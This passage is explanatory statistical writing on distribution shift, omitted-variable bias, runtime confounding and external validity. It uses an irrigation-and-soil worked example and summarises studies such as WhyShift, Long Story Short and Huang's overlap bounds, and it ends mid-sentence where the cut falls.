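### How common each kind of shift is

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest count, using a benchmark called WhyShift. Its first version covers five sources of tabular data, including census records from American states, traffic accidents and taxi rides. The team trained predictors in one place or year, tested them in another, and used Cai and colleagues' method to attribute the drops in accuracy. Conditional shift was the main cause in 80% of the 169 pairs of populations with a large drop. By another count in the same version, it caused more than half of the drop in 87%. The latest version covers 172 pairs from eight datasets, and conditional shift is again the most common kind.

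These shares describe pairs where accuracy fell a lot, so they don't show how often conditional shift occurs in the other pairs. They also depend on which inputs the predictor uses. The task of predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year used only nine inputs, and with more, some of the conditional shift might have become covariate shift.

In a case study by Wang and colleagues, income models trained in California lost 10.3 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, mostly from conditional shift. The shift was strongest among college-educated people in business and educational jobs, which often depend on communication. The researchers suspected language was the cause, because most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census database, the loss shrank to 2.1 points. The same variable did not help in South Dakota, so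 the shift there probably has another cause. The researchers also simulated collecting 250 new records from Puerto Rico, and found that records from the groups with the strongest shift improved accuracy more than records chosen at random.

Algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones. Ensembles of decision trees were among the best methods on the new population in six of the first version's seven main test settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods did when moved from the training population to the new one. Their advantage may simply be that they fit the training population better.

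Conditional shift may be less common outside tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that it is common in tables because of missing variables and hidden confounders, and that images mostly undergo covariate shift because people label the same image consistently. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, unlike a row of census data, which omits most of what determines someone's income.

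A more recent case study, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), found a more even split in eight tasks of predicting entries in business records, such as payment terms, across the COVID-19 pandemic. It classes four as mainly covariate shift and four as a mixture of both kinds. This is weaker evidence than WhyShift's, because the paper reports measures of the inputs, the mix of outcomes and the change in accuracy, but not of the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Accuracy rose in all four mixed tasks, by 8 to 63 percentage points, which could happen if the most common outcome became more common.

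### Economic models against flexible algorithms

Building in knowledge of how the outcome arises may help a predictor work in a new population. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) test this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, using data from 44 groups of participants in 14 experimental economics papers. Each participant had stated what sure amount of money would be worth as much as a given lottery, such as a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. The task was to predict these amounts from the lottery's two possible prizes and their probabilities.

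The economic models were expected utility theory, which has one parameter for risk aversion, and cumulative prospect theory, which has up to four parameters and allows for people overweighting or underweighting probabilities. The black-box models were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which predicts mainly from similar lotteries.

Andrews and colleagues define transfer error broadly, as any measure that depends on the training groups' data and the target group's data. They use three versions:

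- The raw transfer error is the error on the target group of a model trained on another group.
- Transfer deterioration divides that error by the error the same method achieves when trained on the target group itself.
- Transfer shortfall divides it by the best error that any of the methods achieves when trained on the target group.

The two ratios allow for the fact that some groups are harder to predict than others.

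Within a single group, the black boxes did slightly better. Each had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, the error was 1.21 times the random forest's for expected utility theory and 1.06 times for the full version of prospect theory.

The ranking reversed when the team trained each method on one group and tested it on another. They did this for every pair of groups and took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors. If the groups are like random draws from a larger collection, this range has at least an 86% chance of containing the error for a new pair. The ranges for the two types of method overlapped, but the upper ends for the black boxes were about twice as high. Training on three groups at once narrowed the gap but did not close it.

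Andrews and colleagues tested whether the flexible methods did worse because they had learned quirks of one group. They used 30 samples from different countries in which participants had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and the raw transfer errors of the two types of method were indistinguishable. When the team instead treated each lottery as a separate domain, so that models had to predict for lotteries they had not seen, the economic models again did much better.

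In a simplified example from the paper, people in one group value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and people in a second group value it at $4. A third group values a different lottery, which pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, at $11. An expected utility model and a decision tree trained on the first group both predict $3 for the first lottery, so both are off by $1 in the second group. For the new lottery, the tree still predicts $3 because it was trained only on the first lottery, while the expected utility model predicts about $10.90.

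The first two groups differ by a conditional shift, because people in them value the same lottery differently for reasons the inputs leave out. Economic theory doesn't help with this shift, because it also lacks the missing facts about the people. It does help with the new lottery, because it supplies the right form for a relationship that the data cover only in part. The comparison covers only two off-the-shelf algorithms with three inputs, so a more capable model trained on many kinds of choice might transfer better.

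### When a shift does little harm

If no relevant variable is missing and the model has the right form, even a large shift may add little error. Suppose an analyst in the original example records both irrigation and soil depth in the home district, fits a weighted sum to 1,000 records, and uses it in a district where the common and rare types of field have swapped frequencies. The noise floor is 4 in both districts, and the estimation error rises from about 0.012 to about 0.021. If the model omits soil depth, the same shift adds 12.96 to the error on both irrigated and unirrigated fields.

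Under covariate shift, a standard bound on the growth of estimation error is the largest factor by which any type of case becomes more common. That factor is 4 here, so the error can be at most 0.048. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) show that such bounds can be much too pessimistic. They study outcomes that are the sum of two functions, one of a simple feature and one of a complex feature. Ordinary training learns the simple function more accurately, so a large shift in the simple feature multiplies only a small error. The larger error in the complex function grows only as much as the complex feature shifts. The harm can therefore be small when the two features are correlated in training but not in the new population.

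Their proof assumes that the model can represent the true relationship, that this relationship is the same in both populations, and that the new population contains no type of case absent from the training data. They also ran experiments beyond those conditions, in simulations, image recognition and teaching robots by imitation, and found that neural networks handled shifts in simple features better than shifts in complex ones. They suggest that this may be why ordinary training is so hard to beat on benchmarks of distribution shift.

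## Predicting what happens after an intervention

A shift does little harm to a model that has every relevant variable, but when one is missing, an action can cause a harmful shift even within the home district. If a farmer starts to irrigate a field, the predictor that uses only irrigation now predicts 18.8, although the soil hasn't changed. Only a fifth of the unirrigated fields have deep soil, so if all their farmers switched, the crop would average 15.2, the same as on irrigated fields in the first hill district, which have the same mix of soils.

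The prediction is therefore 3.6 too high. For farmers who stop irrigating, it is 3.6 too low, because the predictor returns 11.2 for fields that would average 14.8.

### Where the bias comes from

The two averages that the predictor has learned are

irrigated: 10 + 4 + 6 × 0.8 = 18.8

unirrigated: 10 + 6 × 0.2 = 11.2

Subtracting one from the other gives 4 + 6 × 0.6 = 7.6. The 4 is the effect of irrigation, the 6 is the effect of deep soil, and the 0.6 is the difference between the two groups in how common deep soil is. In general,

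observed contrast = true effect + (effect of the omitted variable × its imbalance)

where the imbalance is the omitted variable's average among treated cases minus its average among untreated ones. If the model has other inputs, what counts is the imbalance that remains among cases with the same values of those inputs.

Because the bias is a product, it arises only when the omitted variable both affects the outcome and is unevenly spread between treated and untreated cases. Rain on the day of harvest affects the crop but is spread evenly, while the price of water might influence who irrigates but not how crops grow. Leaving out either one doesn't distort the estimated effect of irrigation, though leaving out rain can still cause omission error, which doesn't require an imbalance between the groups.

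The two problems can even move in opposite directions. Keep half of the fields irrigated and half of them deep, and vary only how strongly farmers prefer to irrigate deep soil:

| Imbalance in deep soil | Omission error | Bias in the effect of irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5.76 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 5.4 |

Down the table, the forecasts get better but the estimates of irrigation's effect get worse, so an analyst who chose the model with the best forecasts would get the worst estimate of what irrigation does.

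The bias can also hide an effect. If farmers irrigated mainly shallow fields, to make up for the poor soil, the imbalance would be −0.6 and the observed contrast would be 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so irrigation would look almost useless.

Assigning irrigation at random makes the imbalance zero on average, even for factors the analyst didn't record. Data from a randomized experiment can sometimes also help bound the effect of an intervention that wasn't tested. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a trial of one predictive tool to bound the effect of deploying a newer one. The bounds depend on assumptions, such as that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one.

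When a treatment works better for some cases than others, the size of the bias also depends on which cases the analyst wants the effect for. In the version of the example where irrigation adds 5 more on deep soil, it adds 4 on shallow fields and 9 on deep ones. The average effect is 8 for the fields that farmers already irrigate, 5 for the fields they don't, and 6.5 for all fields. The observed difference between irrigated and unirrigated fields is 11.6, which overstates the benefit by 3.6 for the irrigated fields and by 6.6 for the unirrigated ones, whose farmers might be thinking of switching.

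### Bounding the bias from an unrecorded variable

An analyst who has no soil records can't calculate the bias, but may be willing to say how strong a missing variable could plausibly be. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, turn such a judgement into a limit on the bias. They show that

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

and that this holds for flexible machine-learning models as well as linear ones.

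The analyst can calculate S from the records. S² is the mean squared error of the forecast multiplied by a term that depends on how evenly the treatment is spread. For a yes-or-no treatment with no other inputs, that term is one over the share treated plus one over the share untreated. Half the fields are irrigated, so the term is 2 + 2 = 4, and S² = 9.76 × 4 = 39.04.

The other three factors depend on the missing variable:

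- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the variable would explain. Soil depth would cut the error from 9.76 to 4, so its share is 5.76/9.76 = 0.590.
- C_D² measures how much better the variable would predict who gets the treatment. For an average effect, it is the proportional gain in precision, which is one over the variance. Irrigation has a variance of 0.25 over all fields and 0.16 among fields with the same soil. The precision rises from 4 to 6.25, so C_D² = 0.5625.
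- ρ is a correlation between −1 and 1. It measures how closely the errors that the omission causes in the outcome model line up with those it causes in the treatment model.

Without knowing ρ, the analyst can assume the worst, which is that it equals 1 or −1. The largest possible bias is then

√(0.590 × 0.5625 × 39.04) = 3.6

This equals the bias in the example, because the two kinds of error are strictly proportional to each other here. The analyst would report an effect of 7.6 ± 3.6, a range from 4 to 11.2. The true effect is at one end of that range, but the analyst cannot tell from the formula which end.

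Often ρ is smaller. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an extreme case in which a hidden variable U is normally distributed with mean zero, the treatment equals U², and the outcome is the treatment's effect plus U. U explains all the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, but it is uncorrelated with U², so leaving it out causes no bias.

The formula for S implies that adding an input that explains the outcome lowers S. Adding one that predicts only the treatment raises S, because the estimate then relies on the smaller amount of treatment variation that the inputs don't predict, which a hidden variable can distort more easily.

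The method also covers predictions of an average outcome under a treatment. If every farmer irrigated, half of the irrigated fields would have deep soil and the crop would average 17, which is 1.8 less than the predictor's 18.8. Here S² is 19.52, and with the same two strengths the largest possible bias is about 2.5, so the analyst would say that the average lies between about 16.3 and 21.3. The limit is looser than before because soil depth also causes forecast errors on unirrigated fields, which don't affect the yield of irrigated fields.

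### Choosing plausible strengths

An analyst can't estimate the strength of an unrecorded variable from the data, so they have to argue for a value. Chernozhukov and colleagues demonstrate this with 401(k) plans, American retirement savings accounts available only through employers that offer them. In survey data from 1991, eligible workers had $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible ones. Adjusting for income, age, education and five other variables cut the difference to $9,002 in one model and $7,949 in a more flexible one.

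Firms that offer these plans may differ from others in other ways. Many employers, for example, match part of what a worker pays in, perhaps up to 5% of salary. Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that unrecorded features of firms explain as much of the variation in assets as three years of the maximum match would, which is about 4% of the variance that the recorded inputs leave unexplained. By similar reasoning, they assumed that these features explain about 3% of the remaining variance in eligibility. Under these assumptions, the bias in the first model would be at most $4,196, and the effect would be at least about $4,800, or $2,497 after allowing for sampling error.

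They also recommend reporting a "robustness value", the smallest strength at which a hidden variable could overturn the result. It was 5.4% in the first model, so a variable that explains less than 5.4% of the remaining variance in both assets and eligibility can't bring the lower confidence limit down to zero. For the fields, the robustness value is 68%, ignoring sampling error. Soil depth explains 59% of the remaining variance in crops and 36% of that in irrigation, both below 68%, so it could not account for the whole contrast of 7.6.

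Another way to pick a value is to compare the hidden variable with a recorded one, which is called benchmarking. Hidden features of firms could overturn the 401(k) result if they were as strong as income, but not if they were a quarter as strong. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that the stronger case is implausible, since it is hard to imagine a feature of a firm that explains job choice better than pay does. They also benchmark ρ. No recorded variable had a ρ above ½, and using ½ instead of 1 raises the lower limit from $2,497 to about $4,600.

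These are arguments about the labour market, and the survey can't settle them. A sceptic who thinks that keen savers seek out firms with good pension plans could choose a higher value and reach the opposite conclusion. Benchmarking also works only if the records include a variable known to be important. If they include only weak ones, a hidden variable "as strong as anything recorded" will look harmless. The records of irrigation and crops contain nothing to compare soil depth with. Chernozhukov and colleagues add that benchmarks are themselves estimates, and that an analyst could include their uncertainty in the bounds. Because people may disagree over the values, they plot the result for every combination of strengths, so that readers can look up the one they believe.

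Spanos objected to comparing coefficients without accounting for their uncertainty. Confidence limits on the bounds answer that objection, but they don't justify the strengths chosen for the omitted variable's relationships.

A rival approach limits how far the hidden variable can change any case's odds of treatment. The limit, Λ (lambda), resembles the Γ that Sahoo and colleagues put on selection. Irrigation has odds of 1 to 1 over all fields, 4 to 1 on deep soil and 1 to 4 on shallow, so Λ is 4. Chernozhukov and colleagues criticise this approach for assuming more than it needs to. The bias depends on averages, whereas a few cases with extreme odds can make Λ enormous even if the hidden variable is weak overall. For analysts who are used to thinking in terms of odds, they provide a conversion. For the average effect it gives

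C_D² ≤ (Λ − 1)²/Λ × (1 − 3/average precision)

With Λ = 4 and a precision of 4, the limit is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625, which is the exact value for the fields.

### Confounders in the records but not at the point of use

Runtime confounding would arise for the fields if the old records included soil surveys that the app advising farmers couldn't access. Standard practice is to train on the cases that received the treatment, using only the inputs that will be available at prediction time. That produces 18.8 again.

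Coston and colleagues' simplest remedy has two stages. The analyst first uses the treated cases to fit a model that predicts the outcome from all the recorded variables. For irrigated fields, this model predicts 14 on shallow soil and 20 on deep soil. The analyst then applies it to every case, treated or not, and fits a second model that estimates those predictions from the available inputs alone. If the app has no information about a field, the second model predicts the average over all fields, 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 20 = 17.

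Suppose the app has data on the vegetation at the field's edge, which again indicates the soil depth correctly nine times out of ten. The two-stage method then predicts 19.4 where the vegetation suggests deep soil and 14.6 where it suggests shallow soil. The standard method predicts 19.8 and 15.8, both too high because irrigated fields tend to have deeper soil than the vegetation alone would suggest. Giving the standard method a guess of the soil depth based on the vegetation wouldn't help, because the guess adds no information beyond the vegetation.

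Errors in this remedy's first stage carry over into its final predictions. Few irrigated fields are shallow, so the first model might predict a crop of 16 for them instead of 14, which would raise the average for all fields from 17 to 18. Coston and colleagues' main proposal adds a correction. For each treated case, the analyst takes the actual outcome minus the first model's prediction, divides it by the estimated chance that such a case gets treated, and adds the result to the prediction. Irrigated shallow fields fall 2 short of the prediction on average, and farmers irrigate a fifth of shallow fields, so each irrigated one gets a correction of about −10. Averaged over all shallow fields, irrigated or not, the correction is −2, which lowers their average from 16 to 14 and brings the average for all fields back to 17.

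Statisticians call these methods doubly robust because they give the right answer if either the outcome model or the treatment chances are accurate. If the outcome model is right, the gaps average zero, so errors in the treatment chances cause no bias. If both are somewhat wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors. With the crop at 16 and the chance of irrigation estimated at 0.25 instead of 0.2, the answer would be 17.2, still much closer to 17 than the uncorrected 18.

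Coston and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 500 variables, 100 of which were unavailable when predictions were made. They measured the squared distance between the predictions and the true average outcome under the treatment.

| Method | Error | Error when the final model had the wrong form |
|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 16.64 | 35.52 |
| Two stages | 12.32 | 32.09 |
| Two stages with correction | 11.10 | 31.33 |

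In the last column, the final model was restricted to a weighted sum that left out important squared terms. The error from this wrong form was larger than the remedies' gains. The remedies also add estimation error. When the team used random forests, which learned these relationships poorly, standard practice did best as long as there was little confounding.

The team then used more than 30,000 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to predict whether a family would be offered services if the agency investigated. The hidden confounders were the family's race and the allegations made in the call. Standard practice had a mean squared error of 0.290, the two-stage method 0.249 and the corrected version 0.248. Both remedies clearly improved on standard practice, but the difference between them could be due to chance. If the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, always predicting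 0.5 would give an error of 0.25, so the remedies removed a distortion without making the predictions much better than a constant. The comparison also assumes that the agency's records contain every confounder, because the team estimated the errors with the same kind of correction.

A range of likely outcomes goes wrong in the same way as a single prediction. If the noise is normally distributed, 90% of irrigated fields yield between about 13.5 and 24. If every farmer irrigated, only about 78% of all fields would fall in that range, and only about 67% of the newly irrigated ones. An analyst with soil records can correct the range by weighting each irrigated field by one over its chance of irrigation. Deep fields get a weight of 1.25 and shallow ones a weight of 5, which restores the half-and-half mix of deep and shallow fields.

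*Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* extends this idea to predictions for a different population. It multiplies the treatment weight by a second weight that makes the training cases resemble the new population on the available inputs, and adds a correction like Coston and colleagues'. In simulations, the weights alone and the corrected version both reached the intended 90% coverage, and the corrected intervals were as narrow or narrower. On data modelled on a real education trial, the weights alone did slightly better at reaching 90%.

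Both versions require that the training records include every confounder and that the available inputs capture every relevant difference between the two populations. Neither assumption is testable. The second would fail in a new district where deep soil is rarer if the app there had no input that indicates soil depth.

### Confounders lost inside a foundation model

A model can omit a confounder even when it receives that confounder as an input. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a huge general dataset and then adapt, or fine-tune, to a narrower task. It compresses each case into a list of numbers, called a representation, and later predictions use only that list. Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, show that any information lost in the compression acts as an omitted variable.

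Tuning for predictive accuracy doesn't prevent this, because omitting a confounder can badly bias an estimated effect while barely increasing forecast error. Suppose deep soil adds 1 to the crop, and 95% of irrigated fields have it but only 5% of the others do. Ignoring the soil then adds 0.05 to the forecast's error, about 1% of the noise floor, but raises the estimated effect of irrigation from 4 to 4.9. A model trained only to forecast crops may therefore drop soil to make room for a variable that improves the forecast more.

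Vafa and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias, a special case of the one in *Long Story Short*. The bias is zero if what the representation loses about the outcome is unrelated to what it loses about the treatment, so a representation that keeps everything relevant to either one would avoid this bias.

One study examined the pay gap between American men and women. Part of this gap reflects different careers, and the rest is the difference in pay between men and women with the same career history. This remainder has the same mathematical form as the average effect of a treatment on those who receive it, with sex in place of the treatment and career history in place of the confounders, though it isn't a causal effect. The study's foundation model, CAREER, had learned from about 24 million online résumés to predict a person's next job.

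The proposed remedy is to change the goal of fine-tuning in one of three ways. In multi-task tuning, the model learns to predict both wages and sex from one representation. Projection tuning alternates between these two goals. Difference-based tuning predicts wages and sex from career history, subtracts each prediction from the actual value, and learns how the two differences relate.

In the field example, the leftovers reveal the true effect of irrigation. Deep fields yield 19.2 on average, and farmers irrigate 80% of them, so their average irrigation entry is 0.8. An irrigated deep field yields 20, which is 0.8 above the average yield, and its entry of 1 is 0.2 above the average entry. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives 4, the true effect. An unirrigated deep field yields 3.2 below the average, and its entry of 0 is 0.8 below, so the ratio is again 4.

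Vafa and colleagues first tested the methods on real career histories with simulated wages and group labels, so they knew the true gap. All three methods estimated this gap better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially when wages and group depended on the same features of a career. Multi-task tuning improved the estimate the least.

The next test used a long-running national survey with 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019. Ordinary fine-tuning predicted wages with an R² of 0.515, against 0.455 for the best conventional regression. Both remedies predicted less accurately than ordinary fine-tuning, with an R² of 0.503 for projection tuning and 0.468 for multi-task tuning.

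| Adjustment | Women's pay as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Usual summaries of a career, such as years of experience | 88.6% |
| Full history, projection tuning | 90.4% |
| Full history, multi-task tuning | 90.7% |
| Full history, difference-based tuning | 93.4% |

Full histories explain more of the gap than summaries do, regardless of method. One reason is that summaries miss patterns such as a move from computer scientist or engineering technician to manager. Managers with this background earn more than others, and 83% of them are men.

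It is less certain how much more the histories explain, because the three methods' results differ by three percentage points. Their standard errors are only 0.1 point, but these leave out the variation from retraining the models. Vafa and colleagues prefer the 93.4% figure because that method did best on a measure of how well a model captures pay differences, but the measure relies on predictions from CAREER. The table has no row for ordinary fine-tuning, so the evidence that the remedies reduce bias comes from the simulations.

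*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies the four-factor bound to a language model's error on a new population of texts. Reweighting, the usual correction, can match the new texts only on what a numerical representation captures. It misses facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and anything in the text that the representation loses. Lin and colleagues add the largest possible bias to the reweighted error and treat the total as the worst case.

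Lin and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with competition mathematics problems that it had probably seen in training. They estimated its performance on two sets of altered problems, one with only surface details changed and the other requiring different reasoning. The usual correction overestimated performance on both sets. To bring the bound into line with the true scores, they had to assume much stronger omitted variables for the problems that needed new reasoning. The assumed strength covers everything that the correction missed, which may include whether the model had memorised a problem, and it can be calculated this way only when the true scores are known.

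Models can also be trained using the bound. Lin and colleagues trained models to minimise the worst case on two tasks with real labels, rating how positive a sentence is and detecting hate speech. On both, performance on the new population improved as they assumed stronger omitted variables, up to a point, and then declined. The best value for the product of ρ, C_Y and C_D was about 0.8 for the sentence ratings and 0.06 for hate speech, so a setting that suits one task could be far too cautious for another. As with Γ, finding the best value required outcomes from the new population. An analyst without those would have to rely on benchmarks, which have the same weaknesses as in the 401(k) case.

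## Judging whether a measured effect will hold under other conditions

An unbiased estimate shows how large an effect was among the cases studied. Anyone acting in another place or at another time also needs to know whether the effect will be the same size there. External validity is the degree to which an effect measured in one setting holds in others, and an omitted factor can undermine it without biasing the estimate.

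### Why an unbiased effect may not carry over

In one version of the fields example, irrigation adds 4 to the crop on shallow soil and 9 on deep soil. A researcher tosses a coin to decide which home fields to irrigate, so soil depth can't distort the comparison, and finds an average effect of 6.5. That is correct for the home district, where half of the fields have deep soil. Suppose only a fifth of the fields in the hills have deep soil.

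| | Effect of irrigation | Share of home fields | Share of hill fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow soil | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| Deep soil | 9 | 50% | 20% |
| Average effect | | 6.5 | 5 |

If the water costs as much as 6 units of crop, irrigation pays on average at home and loses money in the hills.

The difference of 1.5 is the gap between the two soils' effects, 5, multiplied by the change in the share of deep soil, 0.3. Soil depth is an effect modifier here, meaning that it changes the size of another factor's effect. Unlike omitted-variable bias, this error comes from an imbalance between places, so randomizing the treatment doesn't remove it. A larger experiment in the same district would only make the estimate of 6.5 more precise. In the original example, where irrigation adds 4 on every soil, the effect holds in any district, even though crop forecasts don't.

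A researcher who recorded soil depth can estimate the effect in the hills by averaging the effects for the two depths, 4 and 9, weighted by how common each depth is there. A researcher who didn't record it has to judge how far the effect in the hills could be from 6.5.

### When an experiment leaves some cases out

The problem is worse if the experiment contained no shallow fields at all. Its result would then be 9, and no reweighting could bring it down. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, covers this situation, in which some members of the target population had no chance of entering the experiment. The size of the bias is

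share of the target population left out × difference in effect between those left out and those included

For the home district this is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and for the hills it is 0.8 × 5 = 4. An analyst may have a good idea of the share, for example from an experiment's eligibility rules, but the difference in effect is usually unknown. Huang therefore rewrites the bias as

√(R² × V × p/(1 − p))

where p is the share left out, V is the variance of the effect across the target population, and R² is the fraction of that variance that comes from the split between included and omitted cases. At home V is 6.25 and R² is 1, which gives 2.5 again. Because V depends partly on the omitted cases, Huang replaces it with the variance among the included cases and an assumption, which the analyst can vary, that effects are equally spread in both groups. Even the variance among the included cases has to be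 an upper limit, because nobody sees the same field both irrigated and dry.

The "overlap robustness value" summarizes the result in one number, the value that p and R² would both have to reach for the bias to cancel the whole estimated effect. It equals a/(1 + a), where a is the estimated effect divided by the standard deviation of effects among the included cases.

Huang applies this to an experiment in northern Uganda that gave groups of poor young adults grants averaging about $7,500. Participants had to write an application and pass a screening, so the data leave out people with too little initiative or too few connections to do so.

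| Outcome | Effect in the experiment | Reweighted to the rest of northern Uganda | Overlap robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of vocational training | 337 | 207 | 0.37 |
| Cash earnings (Ugandan shillings) | 14,000 | 7,220 | 0.18 |

To reduce the earnings effect to zero, the experiment would need to have missed 18% of the target population, and this omission would need to account for 18% of the variation in effects. That seems plausible for a program with a screening phase. The reweighted earnings effect also has a standard error of 7,140, so it is weak evidence even before considering who was left out.

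A narrow experiment can have a higher robustness value than a broad one. If the researcher irrigates only deep fields, the effect is 9 and the noise in the crops limits the standard deviation of effects to at most 4, so the robustness value is 0.69. An experiment on all home fields finds the home district's correct effect, 6.5, but its crops vary much more, so its robustness value is only about 0.41. The narrow experiment has the higher value even though it overstates the district's effect by 2.5. Huang explains that making a sample more uniform moves variation out of the experiment and into the omitted cases. A high value is therefore reassuring only if p is plausibly small.

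### Judging unrecorded selection by recorded selection

In many experiments, every kind of case had some chance of being included, but some were more likely to be included for reasons that nobody recorded. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) discusses a Chinese firm that tested working from home on volunteers. The volunteers differed from other staff in recorded ways, such as their commute, and perhaps also in their ability to motivate themselves.

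The method starts with the part of the shift that an analyst can calculate. Suppose the effect of irrigation is 9 on deep soil and 4 on shallow soil, and 70% of the farmers who volunteer for a trial have deep soil, compared with 50% in the district. The effect measured in the trial is 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5, and reweighting on soil depth lowers it to 6.5, a recorded shift of 1. The analyst then considers possible values of Φ (phi), the ratio of the total shift to the recorded one. If Φ = 1, soil depth explains all the selection that matters. If Φ = 2, the true effect is 5.5. The effect reaches zero only if Φ = 7.5.

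An analyst can choose a value for Φ by considering its inverse, which is the share of the covariance between the tendency to take part and the size of the effect that the recorded factors explain. For irrigation to have no effect in the district, soil depth would have to explain only 13% of this covariance. If people volunteer because they expect to benefit, Φ is at least 1, so unrecorded selection moves the estimate further in the direction of the correction for recorded factors. If they volunteer for other reasons, unrecorded selection may move it in the opposite direction.

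For the Ugandan figures, Φ would have to be 2.6 to cancel the effect on training and 2.1 to cancel the effect on earnings. But the calculation leaves out the screening, and the method assumes that everybody could have entered. Andrews and Oster also limit the method to an experiment's own wider population, so it doesn't cover other regions or years. They derive it for cases where participation is close to random, but in a simulation based on real data it stayed reliable when unrecorded factors had a substantial influence on participation.

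The method can also make an effect seem more likely to hold than it is. If the analyst recorded only factors that are irrelevant to irrigation, the recorded shift would be close to zero, and so would any modest multiple of it. Benchmarking a hidden confounder against weak recorded variables has the same problem.

Andrews and Oster cite Hunt Allcott's work on Opower, a program to reduce households' energy use. The program's effects were larger at early sites than at later ones, and adjusting for recorded differences did not close the gap. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) also finds that recorded differences between sites don't fully explain the differences in results, but that they help predict how large the unexplained part is. This supports Andrews and Oster's basic idea. The paper presents using recorded differences in this way as a middle course between assuming that no hidden shift exists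 and preparing for the worst possible one.

### Observing an effect against many backgrounds

The two methods above start from one estimate and place limits on what might be wrong with it. Ribeiro instead looks for effects that have stayed the same while many other factors changed. The background of an effect observation is the state of all the other factors at the time, recorded or not. When someone observes the effect of irrigating a field, the background includes the soil, the weather and the pests.

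Ribeiro defines the external validity of an effect as

1 / (variance of the effect across backgrounds)

Irrigation adds 4 on shallow soil and 9 on deep soil. If the two soils are equally common, the variance of the effect is 6.25 and the external validity, which is the reciprocal of the variance, is 0.16. If irrigation added 4 and 5 instead, the variance would be 0.25 and the external validity 4. If it added 4 everywhere, the external validity would be infinite. External validity depends on the units of the outcome, so it can only rank effects on the same outcome.

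This reverses the usual ideal of an experiment, which is to change one factor and hold everything else fixed. Such a comparison is accurate for the cases compared, but it shows the effect in only one background. The definition works only if the backgrounds have varied. In a trial on deep fields alone, the measured effect would be 9 every time, so its external validity would be infinite by this definition, even though 9 is wrong for every shallow field. Most of Ribeiro's theory is about how to tell when the backgrounds have varied enough.

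### Why both orders matter

Suppose farmers usually fit a water meter when they start to irrigate. Irrigation adds 4 units of yield on any soil, and the meter does nothing for the crop. A typical metered field yields 4 units more than a field with neither, because it is also irrigated. Among irrigated fields, a meter adds nothing. The meter's apparent effect therefore depends on whether the fields being compared are already irrigated, whereas irrigation adds 4 units with or without a meter.

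If every irrigated field has a meter and no other field does, an analyst can't tell from the records which one matters. To separate the two factors, the analyst has to see irrigation added to metered fields and meters added to irrigated fields. Ribeiro states that, in general, observing both orders is necessary for telling a cause from a factor that merely accompanies it.

An estimated effect can be the same across backgrounds and still be wrong when a factor is hidden. If soil depth were left out of the original records, irrigation would seem to add 7.6 on fields both with and without meters. That estimate is wrong because deep soil accompanies irrigation in both groups. The hidden factors also have to vary across the backgrounds being compared.

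Ribeiro arranges the recorded factors in Latin squares, grids in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. The analyst picks a reference case from existing records, such as a shallow, unirrigated and unfertilized field, and looks for other cases that fill the grid. Each cell stands for a field that has the factor named in it and all the factors to its left in the same row.

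| Row | Added first | Added second | Added third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrigation | Deep soil | Fertilizer |
| 2 | Deep soil | Fertilizer | Irrigation |
| 3 | Fertilizer | Irrigation | Deep soil |

Irrigation appears on a bare field in row 1, on a deep, fertilized field in row 2, and on a shallow, fertilized field in row 3. Every pair of factors appears in both orders. All factors are also treated alike, so hidden influences affect them more evenly. The first column gives the cleanest comparisons, because fields that differ from the reference in only one recorded factor have the fewest opportunities to differ in hidden ones. Contamination from hidden factors grows with each column.

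### Enumerating or randomizing the backgrounds

Ribeiro describes two ways to get enough variation in the hidden factors. The first, enumeration, suits cases where the recorded factors change faster than the hidden ones. A farmer might try every combination of water and fertilizer within one season, while the hidden conditions stay the same, then repeat the trials in other seasons. The effects generalize because the trials continue until every possible set of hidden conditions has occurred.

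The second route, randomization, is for hidden factors that change as fast as the recorded ones or faster. No one can list the backgrounds then, but after enough changes they may be as good as random, like the order of a well-shuffled deck. Ribeiro borrows the mathematics of card shuffling. Call the interval between one recorded change and the next a gap, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of hidden changes that fall in each gap. After t rounds, the remaining distance from a random order is proportional to

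(p₁² + p₂² + …)^t

With two equally likely gaps, the remainder halves each round and falls below 1% after seven rounds. If all the hidden changes fall in the same gap, the remainder never shrinks, however many records the analyst collects. Ribeiro proposes two tests on the records. One checks whether these shares stay stable, and the other checks whether enough reordering has occurred. An analyst would keep only the subsamples that pass both.

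### How many records this takes

For m recorded two-valued factors, Ribeiro's rule for filling a square is

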